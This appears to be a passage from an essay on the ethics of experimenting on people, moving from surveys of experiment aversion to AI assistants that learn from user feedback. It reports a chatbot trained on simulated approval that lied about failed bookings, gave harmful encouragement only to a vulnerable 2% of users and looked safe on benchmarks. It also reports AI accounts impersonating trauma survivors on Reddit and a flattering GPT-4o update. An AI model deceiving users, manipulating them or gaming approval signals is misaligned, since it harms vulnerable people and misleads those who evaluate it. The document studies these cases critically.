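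| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | Sum | Object to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
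| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

The sums assume that nobody objects to both policies, so they overstate how much opposition the policies alone could produce. Dietvorst and colleagues collected new data to estimate the overlap. After allowing for it, they found that people rated the experiments (3.48) about as highly as the worse policy (3.44).

They also criticized the medical stories because only the experiment has a hospital director who knows about both badges and posters and withholds one from each patient for no stated reason.

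Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, showed 1,955 people two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants rated the experiment lower, on average, than their own less preferred policy. Overall, 37% rated it below both policies. But when participants ranked the three options, 37% ranked the experiment best and 44% ranked it worst.

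Further replications have not settled whether experiment aversion is robust. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported that the original findings held up poorly across seven studies. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the team found aversion when it repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in six studies with different wording, more answer options and participants from more countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the team had made too many changes at once to show which mattered, and that some of its measures did show aversion.

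Vogt and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. People were most favourable to trials of Covid drugs and vaccines, perhaps because they could see that nobody yet knew what worked.

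A sizeable minority therefore seems to dislike some experiments for reasons beyond the policies they test. The size of that minority depends on the topic and how the experiment is described, and much of the evidence comes from a single research group.

### What attitudes can establish

A survey can't replace a person's consent. If 60% of residents think a trial is appropriate, that doesn't authorize the home to enrol the other 40%. Widespread disapproval doesn't make an experiment wrong either, since people may wrongly believe that experts already know the answer. About one in ten participants in the studies that Meyer and colleagues analysed expressed this kind of belief.

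Ratings also differ from choices. Vogt and colleagues cite another team that asked people how likely they would be to choose a hospital running a trial, and found that the trial neither attracted people nor put them off. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) therefore measures moral approval separately from what people say they prefer and what they choose.

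Surveys are more useful for planning, because they can indicate how many people would probably opt out and what they would want to know first. Vogt and colleagues describe separate work in which saying that everyone had consented reduced objections to trials but did not eliminate them.

Meyer and colleagues find it puzzling that people ask for consent to an experiment but not to an untested policy, even though participants face the same treatments either way. One possible explanation is that a doctor who gives everybody drug A is presumably trying to help each of them, while a doctor who randomizes is also trying to learn, and patients may want to know that. But a doctor who prescribes A out of habit isn't giving the personal care that patients imagine either. The comparison seems to support more openness about untested policies at least as much as it supports experimenting without consent.

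In a talk on these findings, Meyer (2019) argued that hospitals, schools, businesses and governments are often obliged to experiment because they control who gets what. If so, they also control whether anyone finds out about the experiment, which makes notice and debriefing more important.

### Facebook and Reddit

In 2012 Facebook and researchers at Cornell made the news feeds of some users slightly more positive or more negative for a week, to see whether emotions spread. The experiment included 700,000 users, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand.

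When the results appeared in 2014, many users were outraged. The paper said people had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy, but the policy didn't mention research at the time of the experiment. Accepting it performed none of the functions of consent, since users couldn't learn the experiment's purpose, assess its risk or refuse to take part.

Defenders replied that Facebook was always choosing what people saw, and that the effect was tiny. Dietvorst and colleagues would say that people objected to the policy being tested, because deliberately making everyone's feed gloomier would have been unpopular too. Even if the risk was minimal, the study was probably practicable with consent. It needed fewer than one Facebook user in a thousand, so the company could have invited people to join a panel for unannounced experiments and debriefed them afterwards.

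The second experiment had a stronger reason for secrecy and involved more deception. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know how well AI could change minds in real arguments. Starting in late 2024, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another AI model first guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

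The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained that it had broken their rule against undisclosed AI comments and said they would have refused permission if asked. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to respect the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

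Unlike Facebook's users, people on the forum had agreed to let others try to change their minds, but that agreement had limits, including one stated in the forum's rules. The moderators were the obvious people to ask for permission, and the researchers bypassed them. The researchers could have recruited people willing to argue with either a human or a machine without knowing which. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on arguments copied from the same forum, without posting there.

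### When the question is what someone values

Researchers can learn almost nothing about which drug works from a patient's willingness to join a trial, but a resident's willingness to try Routine B is evidence of what the resident values, which is what the carer wants to learn.

Suppose 80% of residents whom B would suit agree to try it, and so do 50% of the others, perhaps out of politeness. A carer who starts with a 40% chance that B suits the resident should raise it to about 52% after a yes and lower it to about 21% after a no. After a yes, routine B is worth about 7.2 a week, compared with 7 for A, so the resident's agreement changes the carer's best guess before the trial begins.

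This biases a home's experiments on volunteers. With the same figures, B would suit 24 of 60 residents, and about 37 would agree to try it. It would suit 19 of those 37, just over half. If the home then gave B to everyone because most volunteers liked it, 36 of the 60 would be worse off.

The carer also can't get permission for every question in advance, because asking for permission is itself a question. The first question should therefore be easy to refuse and reveal little about the resident, such as "Do you mind if I ask what you'd like to change?" If the resident does mind, asking why would continue the study they have just declined.

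Some people may accept a new routine but not want anyone to draw conclusions about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, explored which inferences people accept. They built a tool that analysed people's past ChatGPT conversations and showed them what an AI system could infer about them beyond what they had said. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves.

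Most of the 18 participants were more curious than upset. Comfort averaged 4 out of 5, although 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The average was 4.82 for inferences that people found neither intrusive nor surprising, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. "Oh, my God, it knows," one woman said in response to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated.

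Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They judged 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. They also objected when the system treated a single request as a lasting trait, or material for a class as a personal interest.

Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company would use the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that would act on the user's behalf. People were also more protective of inferences about their relationships than about their interests.

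The study was small, and most participants used AI daily. They had also volunteered to have their conversations analysed, so anyone who objects to being studied at all would not have taken part. Discomfort among users in general could be considerably higher.

Still, the results suggest that getting general consent once isn't enough. A resident might be happy for the carer to remember that they like singing, but not to tell the home's manager that they have seemed lonely since quarrelling with their daughter. The carer could let residents see the notes about them, correct mistakes and decide who else may read the notes. Corrections would also teach the carer something they hadn't learned by watching.

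A resident who refuses all of this may end up with a routine that suits them less well, and they are entitled to accept that loss. If the resident pushes away their soup, the carer can't help noticing and should offer something else. But the carer shouldn't write it down for later analysis, or serve the soup again tomorrow to see what happens.

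## What tests and incidents show about AI systems that learn from users

A carer in a nursing home learns about a few dozen people at a time, but a company with an AI assistant can question millions, watch them and try out replies on them. It can then use their reactions to change how the assistant treats everyone. Researchers have studied this kind of learning mostly with simulated users, but companies have also tried it on real ones.

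### Asking when the answer is worth the trouble

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built their rule for choosing between asking and acting into an assistant called REVOIR. They tested REVOIR on two tasks, with a language model playing the user in both.

The first task used 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as "Who won the World Cup?", which could be about men's or women's football. When the first answer was final, REVOIR was more accurate than assistants that reasoned step by step before asking or answering. Two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate, but with one language model they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In another version of the task, where the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method in a comparison using a small language model.

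In the second task, the assistant cooked in a simulated kitchen for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR had examples of people's preferences to learn from. It satisfied 59% of preferences for people in those examples and 56% for new people. An assistant trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

Even an assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. By Good's theorem, free information can't hurt an agent that uses it well, so this assistant presumably used the answers poorly. Some of REVOIR's advantage therefore probably comes from how it interprets answers, not from how it decides when to ask. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied only about half of the preferences, which was no better than always asking, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

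Ordinary reasoning models asked too few questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer about the ambiguous questions, it sought very few clarifications, and its answers didn't steadily improve. They think it spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than on considering whether it needed to know more. A model can sometimes work out a fact by reasoning, but it can't learn whether a particular person drinks milk by thinking longer about omelettes.

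Nobody had to answer these questions or eat the meals, so the tests can't show how much trouble the questions would cause, and the researchers had to choose a figure. In the kitchen test, they set the trouble of one question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying all of someone's preferences is worth 1. For a person with ten preferences, satisfying one more is then worth as much as avoiding 200 questions. The researchers chose such a low figure because the rival methods didn't account for the trouble of asking. A real assistant would have to learn how much each user minds interruptions, along with their other preferences.

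The simulated users also started with a fixed idea of what they wanted, while real people may have no settled preference or may answer out of politeness, as Dorothy did when she picked a drawing pad. REVOIR worked well with an inattentive simulated user, and human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step.

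### Training on simulated approval

REVOIR tries to work out what a user wants before it acts. Developers can also train a chatbot on signs that users approved of what it did, such as a thumbs up. This learning is riggable because the chatbot can influence the approval it learns from.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where this could lead. They started with a small chatbot that already had safety training, then repeated three steps:

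1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, with some random variation in its replies.
2. The simulated users give conversations a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training makes the approved kinds of reply more likely and the others less likely.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings that the researchers had designed:

- In conversations like therapy, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
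- When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. The user couldn't see the error message, and so couldn't correct the chatbot.
- When people were wondering whether to try something harmful, it left out the dangers.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with the user, however extreme the user's view.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then changed the users' feedback so that only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest responded sensibly. The chatbot learned to recognize that 2% from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

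This would look like progress in an average satisfaction score. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of the chatbot both before and after training. Among the vulnerable 2%, approval rises from 20% to 90% because the chatbot has started telling them what they want to hear. Overall approval rises from 69% to 70.4%, but that figure doesn't show which users the gain came from.

The remedies the researchers tried worked only in part. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which could make a harmful chatbot look safe. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking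 people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The stopping rule made the problem worse. Williams and colleagues trained until approval levelled off, then evaluated the version with the highest approval because a developer would probably choose it too. If the chatbot has learned to manipulate the approval score, this rule selects the version that manipulates it most effectively.

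These experiments show what a chatbot can learn to exploit if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. Another language model supplied the feedback, and the researchers concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. They didn't use real people because it would have been very costly and might have been unethical. The ethical concern seems decisive for the therapy setting. Nobody knew beforehand whether a chatbot would single out the vulnerable 2%, but no reasonable minority of experts would recommend such a chatbot to someone struggling with drugs. Simulation answered the question without putting any users at risk.

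### A live test at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the hearts that users leave under its messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers used a million examples to train a separate model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving predicted hearts no weight, some weight or more weight.

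Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The version with some weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with the most weight received 28% more. If the version with none received one heart per thousand messages, the larger gain would be 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

The researchers noticed the chatbot became more positive and "bubbly". People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

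Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who leave more of them are more likely to come back. If a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For someone with a 50% chance of returning, that means a chance of about 52%. This may only be because people who already like a chatbot do both, and coming back doesn't prove that the chatbot serves them well.

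The result of the live test was largely predictable. Across ten earlier models, the predicted and actual numbers of hearts had a correlation of 0.95. In tests without users, both heart-seeking versions had already scored somewhat lower than the plain one on helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues thought the milder version struck a healthy balance, but some users got the stronger version, which its developers expected to be friendlier and less useful.

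Reasonable people could disagree about whether a friendlier tone is worth slightly worse help, because the answer depends on their values. Counting the hearts users leave couldn't settle the question, because users mostly give them for friendliness. Hearts are also more common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the chatbot. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may never leave one, so their chatbot becomes bubblier to please other people.

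A user who taps a heart tells the company that they liked a message. They aren't agreeing to a change in everyone's chatbot, or to a test of how many more hearts the chatbot can get. Meta could have let some users try each version for a week, then asked which they would rather keep. That would have produced less data but a much clearer answer.

### How much approval explains flattery

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and echo their beliefs *sycophancy*. A common explanation is that people prefer agreeable replies, so a chatbot trained on their preferences learns to agree. Recent studies suggest that this explanation is incomplete.

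Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, first to predict text, then to imitate good replies, and then to produce replies that people prefer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose whole training process is public, and finds that most of it appears in the first two stages. Developers choose the material for those stages, so blaming users understates the developers' responsibility.

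*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three large collections of people's choices between replies. On average, the preferred replies validated the user somewhat more, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate rather than flattery. The pressure on chatbots to agree is real, but it depends on the subject, whether the user is right, and how the researchers collected the choices.

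These findings don't contradict the experiments by Williams and colleagues. In the usual training method, paid raters choose between replies and the chatbot has no information about the raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. A chatbot trained on its own users' approval can use their conversations to learn what works on each kind of person. So the evidence that preferences explain little of today's sycophancy is weak reassurance about training on users' reactions.

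Real conversations give some reason for concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

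In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Some people had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word, sent them, and later regretted it. "It wasn't me," some wrote. A thumbs up records a user's initial judgment but not any later regret, which may come weeks afterward or never reach the company.

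The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the tool measured potential for harm, which may often not have led to actual harm. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that many people may simply want to defer to someone else. If so, an assistant that writes the message is giving them what they value. A company can't use ratings to distinguish these users from the ones who will regret it, so it would have to ask them again later.

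### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they said. OpenAI reported a week later that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. But some of the company's expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

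OpenAI's explanation resembles what happened in the simulations. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A larger user trial wouldn't have helped, because it would only have confirmed that users liked the model at first. The useful evidence was that the testers' judgment conflicted with the trial results. In medicine, a conflict like that is a reason to run a better trial before changing everyone's treatment. OpenAI could have kept the trial small and asked participants a week later whether the advice had been any good.

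The harm fell on ChatGPT's users in general, and probably most heavily on people who were angry, frightened or losing touch with reality. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models for users' long-term well-being, describes reports of conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming a user's increasingly strange beliefs. It treats OpenAI's withdrawals of flattering updates as a sign that such behaviour isn't rare.

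Users had agreed to use a product that changes from time to time, but OpenAI hadn't announced this change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The company ended the episode quickly, in response to complaints and what it saw in the first days of use rather than under a stopping rule. But complaints work best when people notice that something is wrong, and users who enjoy hearing a bad plan praised have little reason to complain.

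OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new models early. Volunteers would know they were testing something, but people who sign up for unfinished software may be better than most at spotting flattery.

### What companies disclose

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, Barnes (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* that troubling questions remained despite the company's efforts to make its products safe. Whether the title is fair depends on what counts as a test. Anthropic has disclosed several ways of learning from its users, which require very different things of them.

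The least troubling way to learn what people value is to invite them to say. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, a page about one of its research teams, reports that nearly 81,000 users accepted an invitation to describe how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. They knew they were taking part in a study and gave only their time.

The same team also studies at scale how people use Claude, and Anthropic changes Claude's behaviour in response to the findings. In a pilot project, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 coding sessions for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of conversations, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then checked the final version.

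This is observation rather than exploration, because the research didn't change the answers anyone got. The users lost no time and ran no risk of a worse reply. They may have lost some control over what others learn about them, and people in the small study by Monteiro and colleagues minded this more when the information left the company that had collected it. The checks were also internal. A company's privacy lawyers can judge whether a study protects people's data, but they aren't an independent committee asking whether it should take place.

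The pilot excluded customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans and those who use its models through their own software. This may have been a sensible way to protect business secrets, but it meant that people with individual accounts bore the burden, however light, of being studied.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, part of that code appears to scan what programmers type into the company's coding assistant for signs of frustration. Swearing is good evidence that an assistant has got something wrong, and users don't have to do anything extra to provide it. An assistant that apologizes and tries another approach is acting like the carer who sees a resident push away the soup. Keeping a tally is more like writing down the refusal for later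 analysis, and a sentence in the product's settings would have let users decide whether they minded.

None of these examples involves giving some users a worse product to see what happens, as Meta's test arguably did. So "test subjects" is too strong a term for the people whose conversations Anthropic analysed, though it would fit users who unknowingly received different versions of a model.

Anthropic also has an unusual legal duty. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened its share sale, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Those people surely include its users. But this duty doesn't require the company to ask users what they want, and its board could weigh their interests carefully without their ever knowing.

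Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the much broader charge that generative AI is now an experiment on the whole of society without checks comparable to those in medicine. Medicine adopted its rules after Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials observed men with syphilis for four decades. Software companies got the public used to being experimented on by releasing products in permanent "beta", or test, form and watching what people did with them. Regulators often leave the subjects of the experiment responsible for their own safety.

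Taylor is right that companies learn from harms that users didn't agree to risk. But a company that releases what it believes is its best product, and then watches how people use it, is acting on its best guess. Calling every release an experiment would subject all new products to rules made for deliberate exploration. A company that stopped watching how people use its product would escape those rules and do more harm. Taylor's stronger point is that people can't see these experiments, so regulators need some way to examine them. This need is clearest when a company chooses what to show someone in order to learn from their reaction.

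### Experiments that nobody designs

At Meta, people chose the three versions of the chatbot and decided how to divide the users, but software can also make such choices by itself. In 2016, Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that companies were already trying out autonomous systems for experimentation on a massive scale. They thought the controversy over Facebook had drawn attention to experiments that people design, and that too little attention had gone to the distinct risks of systems that experiment on their own. They were especially concerned about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare, and warned that some common safeguards might not work on autonomous systems.

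A health app might use Thompson sampling to choose between a gentle and a stern reminder to take a pill. No person decides which reminder a particular patient gets on a particular morning. A review committee can't examine each choice, but it can examine the two reminders, limit how many times the app may send one that seems to be failing, and require the app to stop when a patient objects. The patient can agree to these reminders and rules in advance.

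A chatbot makes this harder because it can produce replies that nobody has listed in advance. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot's replies varied at random, not as part of a planned experiment. Some happened to encourage a harmful wish, and training reinforced whatever users had rewarded. A committee could not have reviewed those replies beforehand, and the company could not have described them to users when asking for consent. Limiting the harm would have required choosing a different reward or keeping that kind of training away from people in distress.
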